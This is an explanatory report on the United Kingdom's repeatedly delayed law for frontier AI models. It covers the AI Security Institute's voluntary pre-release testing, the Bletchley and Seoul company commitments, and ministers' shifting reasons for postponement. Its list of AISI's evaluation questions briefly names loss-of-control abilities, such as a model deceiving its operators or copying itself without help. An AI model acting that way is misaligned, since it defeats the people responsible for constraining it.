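# The United Kingdom's delayed law on the most powerful AI models, and the emergency powers ministers hold without it

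## Testing frontier AI by agreement, 2023 to mid-2024

Frontier AI is the usual British term for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies make them, and many chatbots, coding assistants and other products run on them. The United Kingdom has no law written for these models. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests them when their makers agree. In 2024 the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies, but ministers have since postponed the bill repeatedly, and on 4 December 2026 no such bill was before Parliament. If an AI system caused an emergency before one passed, ministers would have to rely on powers that Parliament granted for other dangers, above all the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make temporary law in a crisis.

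Testing by agreement began in 2023, under the Conservative government of Rishi Sunak. Most of the later argument is about whether it is enough.

### Why a government would test a model before release

Companies train frontier models on very large amounts of data, and the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) acknowledged that developers do not always know a model's capabilities before testing it. Some of those capabilities could be dangerous, such as skill at breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Other businesses build the same model into their products, so one flaw can appear in many places at once. The government gave the example of a biased model running automated processes in both healthcare and recruitment.

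Testing a model before release gives the developer time to fix any problems found or hold the model back. The timing matters most when a company plans to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because nobody can recall them once other people have copies.

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, explained why a government should do the testing. He was speaking at the Royal Society in London, a week before he hosted an international summit on AI safety. He said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, that they were competing to build the best models quickest, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He added that only governments can properly assess risks to national security. Testing whether a model's advice would really help a weapons maker requires secret knowledge of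 weapons, which companies mostly lack. On the most extreme danger, that people might lose control of AI altogether, he said that it was unlikely and that some experts thought it would never happen, and he told the public not to lose sleep over it.

### The institute and its legal status

In April 2023 Sunak and his technology secretary announced a £100 million taskforce on AI models. Markson, in *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’*, described it as a start-up inside government, meant to build the first team in any G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June, and in September it was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 2 November, the second day of the summit at Bletchley Park, it became the AI Safety Institute, and Hogarth remained chair. Ministers renamed it the AI Security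 Institute in February 2025.

AISI started as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It took over the taskforce's research and testing, while the department kept the taskforce's other two jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the country's own AI capabilities. The government promised to keep annual funding at its 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided AISI could show it still needed the money. It also promised the institute priority use of public supercomputers. The department's AI staff grew from about 20 in February 2023 to more than 160, including AISI's, by the end of that year.

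The founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave AISI three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to carry out basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. Evaluation meant four kinds of question at the start:

- whether a model would help someone commit a cyberattack, make a biological or chemical weapon or run a disinformation campaign
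- what it might do to society, for instance through bias, manipulation or damage to trust in elections
- whether its safeguards hold when a determined attacker tries to break them
- whether it has abilities that could lead to loss of control, meaning that the people responsible for a system can no longer constrain it; deceiving its operators and copying itself without help are two such abilities

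AISI, which its founding paper describes as "not a regulator", does not pass or fail the models it evaluates. Ministers said that the institute would not certify any system as "safe", since tests may not reveal the full extent of what a model can do, and that it would not be responsible for decisions about release. If its staff found a dangerous capability, they would discuss ways to reduce the risk with the developer and work with the rest of government.

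Ministers announced AISI in a command paper, a document that the government presents to Parliament. No Act of Parliament set it up, so it has no statutory duties or powers. It cannot order a company to hand over a model or answer a question, fine anyone, or delay a release. Ministers can rename, move or close it by their own decision. They have already renamed it, and they moved it to the Cabinet Office when Andy Burnham's government dissolved DSIT in 2026, as Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reported.

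The lack of powers was deliberate. Sunak's response to the risks he described was "not to rush to regulate", partly because he generally preferred to encourage innovation and partly because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". AISI was supposed to develop that understanding first, but it relied on the companies' goodwill for access to the models.

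### What the companies promised at Bletchley and Seoul

The Bletchley summit of 1 and 2 November 2023 produced two texts that are easy to confuse. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed the better-known one, the Bletchley Declaration. It set out a shared view of the problem, and ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* highlighted its warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. The declaration placed no obligations on companies.

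The companies joined on the second day, at a smaller session on testing. The chair's statement from it, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists the EU, ten countries (China was absent) and ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. They recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society. Developers accepted that they had a responsibility to test, and governments accepted a growing role in making sure that someone outside the company did so too.

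The statement falls short of a promise to hand over models. It has no dates, no list of models and no definition of the access testers should get. It also leans towards giving the lead role to the government of the country where a company develops its models. Eight of the ten companies were American, and a ninth, Google DeepMind, was based in London but had an American parent. The lead role would therefore fall to the US government in most cases, although the statement preserves the right of other governments to protect their own citizens from models deployed in their countries.

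Earlier in 2023 Sunak had separately announced a firmer undertaking, that leading companies would give the taskforce "priority access" to their systems. In AISI's founding paper the UK government said only that it would seek the same access for the new institute, and gave no terms. By February 2024 ministers were writing that developers had "committed to sharing the most powerful AI models with governments for testing", which is stronger than anything in the chair's statement. How far the companies kept the pledge became clear only later, as AISI asked for particular models.

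The UK and South Korea hosted a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, which produced a longer and more exact set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These had sixteen signatories on 21 May. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments ask each company to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has a copy of the full text in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

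1. The company assesses the risks of a model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds, which are the points at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it. It explains how it chose them and gives examples.
3. It describes the measures that will keep risk below those thresholds, such as changing how the model behaves or guarding its weights against theft.
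4. It lays down in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. "In the extreme", it will not develop or deploy the model at all.

The last step is the strongest promise any of these companies had made to a government about frontier AI, and on paper it comes close to what a safety law might demand. Its weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed one. Companies should take outside testing into account, again as appropriate. The text does not oblige a signatory to give AISI a model before release. Where it calls for sharing details too sensitive to publish, it mentions the company's home government first, which for most of the signatories is not the British one.

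These commitments are voluntary. A company that breaks one faces no legal penalty, and no one has the job of ruling on whether a breach has happened. Outsiders might not find out about a breach, since much of what they know about a company's compliance comes from the company. A company may also change its approach, including its thresholds, if it says so publicly and gives its reasons. The risks of a breach are bad publicity and new legislation from a government that has lost patience.

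### The Conservative position on binding rules

The Conservatives had already decided how to regulate AI in general. In March 2023 they published a white paper, the type of document in which a British government sets out its policy plans, often ahead of a bill. It proposed no new regulator and no general AI law. Existing regulators, such as those for data protection, competition and medicines, would apply five principles within their own fields:

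- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress (a person can challenge a decision and have it put right)

The principles had no statutory force either, so regulators had no legal duty to follow them. In February 2024 ministers asked several regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April, and offered £10 million to build their skills. The scheme was based on the idea that risk depends on use. The same software may be harmless in a video game but dangerous in a hospital, a setting the medicines regulator knows.

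The government admitted in its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation that frontier models fit this scheme badly. A general-purpose model does not belong to any one regulator's field. The law also tends to place responsibility on the last business in the supply chain. The response gave the hypothetical example of an accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, which built it on a foreign company's model trained on biased data. If the tool rejects a well-qualified applicant, equality law can be applied to the accountancy firm but is difficult to apply to the company whose model caused the problem. Ministers concluded that developers of the most capable general-purpose models "face the least clear legal responsibilities" while their systems carried some of the greatest potential risk.

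They therefore made a case for later placing binding requirements on that small group of developers. A law might identify the models it covers by the computing power used to train them, together with tests of what they can do in risky areas. The thresholds would have to change as the technology did. Duties might cover transparency, risk management and corporate governance. The paper left open what new powers regulators would need and at what stage it could be necessary to pause a model's development.

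Ministers set no timetable for legislating. They would consider a law only if existing safeguards were no longer adequate, existing legal powers could not deal with the risk, and they were not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary measures. They would also need a targeted measure that reduced the risk without "unduly dampening innovation and competition".

There is a fair argument for waiting, since a law written in early 2024 around that year's models might have aged quickly, as ministers feared. But the same paper weakens the case for voluntary arrangements by conceding that competition between companies is intense, that commercial incentives may not match the public good, and that such arrangements get harder to run as more firms build powerful models. It also makes legislation wait until the risks are better understood. Providing that understanding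 was AISI's job, and it depended on models that companies were free to withhold.

### How a bill becomes law

Turning any of this into binding rules would take an Act of Parliament. Parliament works in sessions, which usually last about a year. Each opens with the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the bills the government plans to introduce, though the government can drop any of them or introduce others. A bill begins in either the House of Commons or the House of Lords with a first reading, which is a formality. At second reading members debate and vote on its general purpose. In committee they go through it clause by clause and can amend it, at report stage the whole House considers further changes, and third reading is the final vote. The other House then repeats the process, and the two exchange amendments until they agree on one text. The bill becomes an Act when the King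 gives Royal Assent, though parts of it may come into force months or years later. A bill still unfinished when the session ends is lost unless Parliament has agreed to carry it over, and all unfinished bills are lost at a general election.

Acts often leave the detail to regulations, which ministers write under powers the Act gives them. Parliament can usually accept or reject regulations but can rarely amend them. Regulations are therefore much quicker to make than a bill is to pass, which suits a technology whose legal thresholds need frequent updating. But ministers can make regulations only within the limits of an Act already in force, and in mid-2024 no Act gave them a power designed for frontier AI models.

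## The election promise and the short bill, June to December 2024

Labour went into the July 2024 general election promising the kind of law that the Conservatives had put off. In its manifesto of 13 June, quoted by Computer Weekly, it said it would make AI models safe by "introducing binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour did not name the companies, and the law firm Akin, in *UK Labour Party's Manifesto Introduces Regulation of AI* (2024), noted that nobody had confirmed which ones it meant.

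Labour won the election on 4 July. With a working majority that the law firm Pinsent Masons put at 180, it could expect to pass almost any bill it introduced. In the King's Speech on 17 July, which listed the government's first bills, the King said that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to impose duties on the developers of the most advanced AI models.

The speech and the manifesto describe the same companies, but the commitment in the speech is weaker. Labour had promised to introduce regulation. The government now promised only to seek to, which it could do even if it later gave up. The word "appropriate" also let ministers decide later what kind of law they wanted. *The King's Speech 2024* (Prime Minister's Office, 2024), the published text, has the names of planned bills in brackets after the relevant passages. The Employment Rights Bill appears after the sentence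 on workers' rights, just before the one on AI, and even the planned football regulator has a bill beside it, but the AI sentence has none. The law firm Bird & Bird pointed out in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* that the background notes did not clarify this either.

Many people had expected an AI bill that day, according to Euronews (2024). The government could still introduce one, since the speech closes with the customary line that other measures will follow. But it had added another technology bill at very short notice. Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, later told peers that he had received a classified briefing on cybersecurity on his first day and had asked for a bill within a couple of days. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was then included in the programme. Kyle evidently knew what he wanted from that bill, and the wording of the speech suggests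 that ministers were less clear about what they wanted from one on AI.

### What the short bill would have done

Ministers never published the text of the planned law, so any account of its contents relies on their statements and press reports. Computing magazine's *IT Essentials* described it as a short AI bill that would have required frontier developers to share their models with AISI, and reported that ministers had meant to bring it to Parliament in autumn 2024.

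As shadow science secretary, Kyle had wanted more than that. He called for companies to report when they planned to train a model beyond certain capabilities, to test their models under independent oversight, and to meet tough information security standards. In February 2024 he proposed a narrower measure, a statutory code requiring companies to share their test data. By the election campaign, the plan was to give the voluntary commitments legal force and make frontier developers "release their safety data".

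On 26 July, Kyle gave his first details of the law since taking office, in a written statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024). The law would apply to a small number of developers and create no new rules for people and businesses using AI. It would concentrate on "the AI systems of tomorrow and not today" and give AISI a "permanent remit". He argued that this would help growth by ending developers' uncertainty about future rules. Most of the statement was about a plan for the wider use of AI, which he had asked the technology investor Matt Clifford to write.

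Kyle then told technology firms that the bill would not become a "Christmas tree bill", meaning one to which everybody adds a favourite measure, Computing reported. On 5 November he described its two parts to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). One would turn the companies' voluntary code into law, with "compulsion for pre-release of the models for testing by the relevant safety institute". The other would make AISI an arm's-length body, a public organisation that a department sponsors but does not run day to day.

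Kyle also told the peers that the manifesto commitment was to put the voluntary code on a statutory footing. The manifesto had promised "binding regulation" and had not mentioned a code. That phrase could have meant duties the companies had never accepted, but Kyle was now describing it as legal backing for promises they had already made.

He went further on 3 December, telling MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, "I am not changing the voluntary code itself" (*Oral evidence*, 2024). He also assured the industry that the level of regulation would stay the same. Hersey (2024), in *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*, reported his remarks as a promise that developers would face no stricter conditions on safety testing.

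It is hard to see how Kyle could have kept both the promise he made in November and the one he made in December. His department later corrected the transcript to say that "the voluntary code" meant the commitments made at the AI safety summits. But the texts from Bletchley and Seoul do not require a company to give AISI a model before release. A law that copied them would therefore have lacked this requirement, which is central to every account of the short bill, and adding it would have made the law stricter than the code. Kyle may have believed that the companies had already promised access, as Conservative ministers had written in February 2024. If so, the companies would probably have pointed out the difference once they saw a draft.

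Kyle also did not say which institute would be "the relevant safety institute" for each company. The United States had its own AI safety institute, and the Bletchley statement leaned towards giving the lead to a developer's home government. If the bill had followed that approach, an American company might have met its British duty by submitting a model to the American institute.

### What a statutory footing would change

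Kyle used "statutory footing" for two different things. For the companies' commitments, it meant turning them into legal duties. For AISI, it meant that an Act of Parliament would set out its existence, functions and powers. Parliament could do either without the other, so an Act could make AISI permanent but leave it as dependent on the companies' goodwill as before. A government reply suggested this outcome. According to *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, a summary by the lawyers' society SCL, ministers wanted the statutory footing to strengthen AISI's *voluntary* work with developers.

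A right of access to models would have to come from duties on companies, so that a company releasing a covered model without submitting it would break the law. The value of the right would depend on the kind of access. Testers can often work through an API, the interface through which other software sends a model questions and gets answers, but some evaluations may need the weights or the training data. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper by academics and the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former Labour prime minister, called for a clear justification for each step beyond ordinary access, partly to protect trade secrets and partly because other governments might ask for as much access as Britain got. Kyle did not say how much access he would ask for.

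Information duties would cover what testing alone cannot show, such as the results of a company's own tests or a serious failure after release. Before the election, Kyle had promised to make companies share their safety data, but he did not repeat the promise in his evidence to either committee that autumn. The Tony Blair Institute went beyond anything ministers proposed. It wanted the bill to cover incident reporting and to give AISI a mandate to share relevant findings with sector regulators and, with limits to protect trade secrets, with the public. That would help a regulator dealing with a biased recruitment tool built on a foreign model it could not examine.

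Ministers announced nothing about penalties. Lord Strasburger asked Kyle on 5 November whether AISI would have "teeth to step in" if it found something unsafe in a model. Kyle did not say yes or no, but answered that the danger was serious, that governments had some control over how AI developed, and that he was working with regulators and other countries. A duty without a penalty might still influence large companies, which dislike being seen to break the law, but it would give AISI little power over a company that refused to comply.

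The Tony Blair Institute set out the possible sanctions:

- fines or criminal penalties
- a delay to a model's wide release
- loss of access to government contracts or to British resources such as UK Biobank, a large store of health data

The paper was sceptical about most enforcement powers. It argued that fines have a limited effect on companies' behaviour, and that Britain could not block a release worldwide without other countries. It still supported including some powers in the bill, as a signal. It argued against AISI using them, because companies cooperate with AISI as a trusted technical body and might stop if it could punish them. Staff from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to the paper, and their employers had an obvious interest in that conclusion, although this does not make the argument wrong. The paper suggested that ministers could impose penalties based on AISI's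 evidence until a regulator existed, but warned that this could make enforcement political. Kyle hoped to avoid that by moving AISI away from ministers.

Kyle described the institute's independence more fully than any other part of the plan. He told MPs that as an arm's-length body with objectives in statute, AISI would stay out of "the rough and tumble of politics", and no minister would be able to play games with it, "including me". An Act could secure some of this independence by preventing ministers from changing the institute's purpose by announcement and letting it publish unwelcome findings with less fear of the consequences. But departments normally control the budgets of such bodies and often their senior appointments, so AISI's independence would depend more on the details of the Act than on its arm's-length status. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory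 body, was supposed to become independent but never did, and the Tony Blair Institute argued that this made it less effective.

Putting AISI in an Act would in itself give it some protection from abolition. Without one, the technology secretary could rename AISI by announcing it at a conference in Munich, as Kyle's (2025) letter to the chair of the Commons science committee shows. If an Act had fixed the institute's name and functions, he would have needed Parliament's agreement to change them, either through another Act or through regulations if the first Act allowed it. Even then, AISI would be "permanent" only until a later Parliament decided otherwise, and a government that disliked it could cut its funding without repealing anything.

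Sarah Olney, a Liberal Democrat MP, argued in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* (2025) that AISI should have regulatory powers to deal with the risks of the most advanced systems. Kyle never promised this and the Tony Blair Institute advised against it, though Olney wrote as if everyone involved knew it was necessary. Tech Monitor reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, welcomed the King's Speech line as a first step towards comprehensive legislation. The Tony Blair Institute could accept a narrow bill only alongside a timetable for dealing with other AI risks and more money for existing regulators. Those regulators had received £10 million for their AI skills, while AISI was due £400 million by the end of the decade.

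### What ministers left undecided

The outline had only two parts, but the bill would have needed a legal definition of "the handful of companies". Parliament could have named the companies or bound everyone who signed the Seoul commitments. Either list would have been clear at first but soon out of date, because a new developer would not have been covered until ministers added it. Binding only the signatories would also have rewarded companies that had refused to sign. There were sixteen signatories in May 2024, which is more than a handful, and they included firms that few people would place at the frontier.

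A definition based on models avoids that problem but creates others. The usual measure is training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and President Biden's executive order on AI had one ten times higher. A company can estimate this number before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply. But compute only roughly tracks danger, and a small model trained for a harmful purpose could fall below the threshold. A threshold based on cost, such as the $100 million in a Californian bill of 2024, has the same weakness, and training also gets cheaper over time.

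Capability is closer to what the law is meant to control. But nobody can be sure what a model can do until someone has tested it, and the definition is supposed to determine which models must be tested. The Tony Blair Institute expected a combination of measures that officials would update as the technology changed. It therefore wanted Parliament to leave thresholds, access rules and test standards to departments and expert bodies rather than write them into the Act. Regulations would suit that purpose, but MPs would have voted for the bill without knowing exactly whom it covered.

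Kyle was clearer about timing, saying that testing would come before release and that sector regulators would be responsible for AI once it was in use. Allison Gardner, a Labour MP on the Commons committee, worried about the handover from one body to another. She gave the example of health, where one regulator approves a device and a different one inspects the hospital that uses it. For a general-purpose model there may be no second regulator. A model's risks also depend on who uses it and what they connect it to. Testers can't foresee all of that, so the Tony Blair Institute wanted monitoring after release as well. Kyle did not say how long before release a company would have to submit a model, or what would happen if AISI found a serious danger and the company released the model anyway. A duty that begins with release would also miss a model that a company kept for its own use.

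A consultation was the obvious place to settle these questions, and Kyle promised one "shortly" in July 2024. The government used the same word in its reply to the Commons committee's report on AI, but it held no consultation that year, and Olney was still asking for a date in September 2025. Ministers published no draft bill, and it is unclear whether they had a finished one. Computing, in *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*, relayed two accounts that Labour figures had given the Guardian. A senior source said that there were still "no hard proposals" for the legislation, while another suggested that a bill had been ready before Christmas and ministers had been reluctant to introduce it.

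## The postponements, December 2024 to July 2026

People originally expected the AI bill at the end of 2024, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), but ministers did not introduce it. Explanations came weeks later, mostly from unnamed Labour sources.

Kyle had already hinted at his priorities when he gave evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 3 December 2024. The transcript, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024), records the chair, Chi Onwurah, asking what MPs should hold him to account for in six months' time. He named research that served national priorities, the digital overhaul of government departments, and technology that would give people more control over public services. He left out the AI bill, although later in the session he said that nobody could go on television and justify leaving such powerful technology to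 a voluntary code.

The New Statesman (2026) traced the government's commitment to AI to a cabinet meeting in November 2024, when ministers were discovering how little of their programme they could afford. That month Kyle was describing his bill to peers. He thought a law would help growth, but his colleagues could easily see a new duty on AI companies as a risk to growth.

### Waiting for Washington

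On 11 February 2025 Patrick Vallance, the science minister, told the Commons science committee that "there is no Bill at the moment", only "a series of discussions around what it might look like" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Science Minister*, 2025). Jon Pearce, a Labour MP, had asked him whether President Trump's repeal of his predecessor's executive order on AI had affected the drafting. Earlier in the exchange, Vallance had said that the government was committed to the bill, that it would be limited to frontier AI, and that a consultation would follow "in due course".

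That fits the account of the Labour source who knew of no firm proposals better than that of the one who spoke of a finished bill, though it does not prove that officials had never written a draft. Vallance also cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose new model had surprised the industry, as a sign that more than a handful of companies would build large language models. If he was right, Labour's phrase "the handful of companies" was already becoming a poor guide to whom the law should bind.

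On the day he spoke, governments were meeting in Paris for the AI Action Summit, the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul summits. JD Vance, the US vice-president, attacked Europe's "excessive regulation" in a speech there, as TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* recounted, and said governments should foster AI "rather than strangle it". Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. British officials said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Three days later Kyle replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name.

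Later that month Labour sources told the Guardian that ministers would not publish the bill before the summer, because they wanted to please the Trump administration. This second postponement, like the first, was leaked. Lawyers at Lewis Silkin now expected the bill in summer 2025 "if at all".

No minister endorsed the American explanation on the record, and the public events that seem to support it could have other explanations. Ministers gave their own reasons for refusing to sign in Paris. The institute had emphasised national security since its foundation, and its new name matched that emphasis. Kyle was still worried about the most extreme risk, saying at Munich that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Vallance made a more respectable version of the same argument when he told MPs that it was "pretty pointless ending up with completely bespoke regulation in one country".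 A British testing law would have needed mostly American companies to cooperate and probably the US government to tolerate it.

Later events made the explanation more plausible. The White House pressed Britain not to hold back commercial AI development. In September 2025, during Trump's state visit, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. They agreed to promote policies friendly to AI innovation and to have AISI work with its American counterpart. The deal did not prevent Parliament from passing an AI law, but it gave ministers another reason not to introduce one without first telling the US government.

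By the middle of 2026 waiting for Washington was harder to defend, because on 2 June Trump had set up a scheme for federal officials to vet powerful new models before release. In a House of Lords debate two days later (Parallel Parliament, 2026), Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, a Labour peer, said that his order compelled developers to submit their models. Lord Taylor of Warwick asked the government to go "one step further than the Americans" and make a British scheme mandatory, so he evidently thought the American one was voluntary. Either way, the US government had accepted the principle of testing before release, and British ministers could no longer assume that a law based on it would offend the White House.

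### Copyright and the comprehensive bill

In the spring of 2025 ministers began to describe a different law. Vallance told peers on 29 April that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work, and on superintelligence, which would surpass them. It would leave out anything that regulators already covered. Hersey (2025), in *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist*, took this to mean that the government was holding the bill back for more advanced technology than people had expected. Kyle had also talked of future systems in 2024, but the short bill would have covered companies' next models, whereas a law confined to general intelligence might not have applied to any of them.

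A dispute over copyright then changed the plan again. Developers train models on huge amounts of text, images and music, much of it copyrighted, and writers, musicians and publishers wanted them to ask permission and pay. Vallance had told MPs in February that the argument was about a machine that looks at hundreds of thousands of books to learn how to write one, and that nobody disputed the law on plain copying.

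Peers who supported the creative industries had no AI bill to amend, so they used the Data (Use and Access) Bill, a government measure on matters such as digital identity and NHS records. They wanted it to make AI developers disclose which copyright works they had used. According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, the Lords voted this duty back into the bill on 12 May, the Commons removed it on 14 May, and the Lords then restored it in a rewritten form. Kyle complained to the Commons on 22 May that the bill did not mention AI or copyright. In the extract in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025), he offered "a comprehensive solution in legislation" instead. Hersey (2025), in *UK's AI copyright fight can be resolved with 'comprehensive' law, minister says*, reported that Kyle expressed regret at the government's handling of the issue.

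The two Houses agreed on a text on 11 June, about five weeks after the exchanges began. The Commons had rejected the disclosure duties first proposed by Baroness Kidron, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2025). Peers had to settle for a requirement that the government produce an economic impact assessment within nine months.

In the same month ministers replaced the short bill with a comprehensive one covering both AI safety and copyright. They planned to introduce it in the next session of Parliament, which made the King's Speech of 2026 the third target date. This time the reason given for the delay was that the government wanted to do more.

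The copyright dispute is the best documented reason for the delay, since it was public and ended in a recorded promise from a minister. It explains why ministers changed the bill, but not why they had failed to introduce the earlier one in 2024, months before the fight over the Data Bill. Kyle's solution also had some merit, because the same companies train the models and would submit them for testing, and a narrow AI bill would have attracted the same amendments as the Data Bill had.

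But the merger made the safety part harder to pass. Testing rules would have affected a small number of companies that had already made voluntary promises. Copyright set a large creative sector against the technology industry, and neither side had much reason to give way. A bill covering both subjects would move only as fast as the slower one. Kyle had ruled out a "Christmas tree bill" in 2024, but he was now adding copyright to the AI bill himself.

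Copyright was still unsettled a year later. Lord Black of Brentwood, deputy chairman of the Telegraph Media Group, told peers in June 2026 that the government had kicked even a simple rule on identifying web crawlers (the programs that collect web pages for AI developers) "into the long grass". Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, said that 274 commercial licences between content owners and AI developers showed that companies could train models legally.

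### A King's Speech without an AI bill

Ministers grew less definite about the comprehensive bill soon after promising it. In February 2025 Vallance told MPs that the government was committed to bringing a bill forward. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that, when asked in June for the date of the consultation, he replied on 2 July that the government was "looking at the case for legislation" that would deliver the manifesto commitment, implying that it had not yet decided to legislate.

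Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary in September. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* noted that ministers had repeated the promise as recently as London Tech Week in June without publishing even a consultation. The new team said less about a law. On 26 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked what plans there were to regulate the development of superintelligent AI. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior minister, answered that people still disagreed about how to define superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it, and pointed to AISI's work on emerging risks (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Nine months earlier Vallance had named superintelligence as one of the law's subjects.

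In March the minister for AI went further and said that AISI did not need more statutory powers, because the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong. Hersey (2026), in *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern*, discussed this alongside a wider shift in emphasis towards building up Britain's own AI industry. The minister's argument depends on Parliament acting during a crisis, when it would be too late to test the model involved before its release.

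The King opened the new session on 13 May 2026. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) lists measures on cybersecurity, health data, national security, police reform, digital identity and facial recognition among the government's plans. The speech did not include an AI bill or repeat the cautious sentence on AI legislation from the 2024 speech. Keir Starmer was by then fighting for his political survival, in what Jones called his sternest test yet.

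Ministers did not announce that they had abandoned the commitment. Lloyd explained the change in the June debate only after Lord Harper, a Conservative, asked why the government had changed its approach. She said that AI was a general-purpose technology and that existing regulators understood the risks and the competition in their own sectors. The government therefore preferred to regulate AI at the point of use, where a business or public body applies it.

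Those are good reasons against having one regulator for all AI, but they do not explain the change. In February 2025 Vallance had made the same case for regulating most AI at the point of use, and in the same answers he promised a separate law for the few models at the frontier. Lloyd said that "most" AI systems should be regulated this way, but she did not give Harper a reason for dropping the law on the rest.

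### Growth and parliamentary time

Ministers were most open about growth. When a peer or MP asked in April 2025 how the government thought AI regulation would affect investment, Vallance replied that it was giving priority to investment and to ensuring that "global AI companies want to call the UK home". His answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is easily read as suggesting that a frontier law would drive companies away, though it does not say so outright. He had earlier told the Commons committee more bluntly that "if you over-regulate in fast-moving technologies, you kill them", but added that a government that missed the danger would also have a problem.

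Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, put the economic case against a new AI regulator most directly in the June debate. He said red tape favours large companies that can afford compliance departments over "scrappy upstarts", and that Britain would lose its place as third in the world in AI under heavy rules. Sunak had also warned the week before against being the first country to act. The objection is strong against a law covering every business that uses AI, but much weaker against the short bill, which would have applied only to a few very large companies.

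There is little evidence either way on whether such companies would leave. Black cited Google, which had just announced that it would give publishers more control over their work worldwide after the British competition authority imposed binding conditions on its search business. Google did not leave, but its search engine already had millions of British users, and a developer deciding where to open a laboratory or release a new model first has more freedom. Uncertainty over regulation can also hold companies back. City AM, a business newspaper, described it as one of the biggest drags on growth, and Kyle had used the same argument in 2024 in favour of legislating. Ministers postponed the bill for two years while saying that it was coming, so companies could not rule out a law or know what it would require.

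Parliamentary time is the weakest of the four explanations. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a Labour supporter of binding rules blamed "competing priorities" for the lack of progress. Every government has more bills than it can pass, and the copyright fight showed how many days a determined House of Lords can take up. But this government had a huge majority, found five weeks for the exchanges over the Data Bill, and had fitted the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill into its first programme at a few days' notice. The short bill ought to have needed less time than most, so when ministers say there is no time for it, they mean that they want other bills more.

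These reasons also changed over time. In the leaks of early 2025 the reason was Trump, in the summer it was copyright, and by 2026 ministers were defending the absence of a law as the right policy. Their concern for economic growth was present throughout, from the cabinet meeting of November 2024 onwards, and is the most likely underlying cause. It would explain why they cared so much about American opinion and why they never seemed to think any other obstacle worth overcoming.

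### Pressure for a law

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, pressed the government for longest. He had introduced a private member's bill on AI. Such bills come from individual members of Parliament and rarely become law unless the government gives them time. In the June 2026 debate, which he had secured, he called for a law covering every sector. It would put principles such as transparency and accountability into law, require businesses to have an officer responsible for AI, and introduce labelling to help with the copyright problem. He gave the example of young people who are rejected for jobs by software without knowing it. When Lloyd defended regulation at the point of use, Holmes asked what would happen in fields with no competent regulator. She answered that all regulation balanced consistency against other aims.

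ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of human extinction, wanted binding rules on the most powerful models instead. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, said in June 2026 that more than 100 members of both Houses had joined its campaign. Steven Croft, the bishop of Oxford, backed the campaign and called for companies to meet minimum testing standards before releasing new models. Andrea Miotti, the group's chief executive, told City AM that "every delay puts us all at risk". The LabourList article went further than most of these supporters, calling for the AI bill to make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, with AISI as the regulator enforcing the ban.

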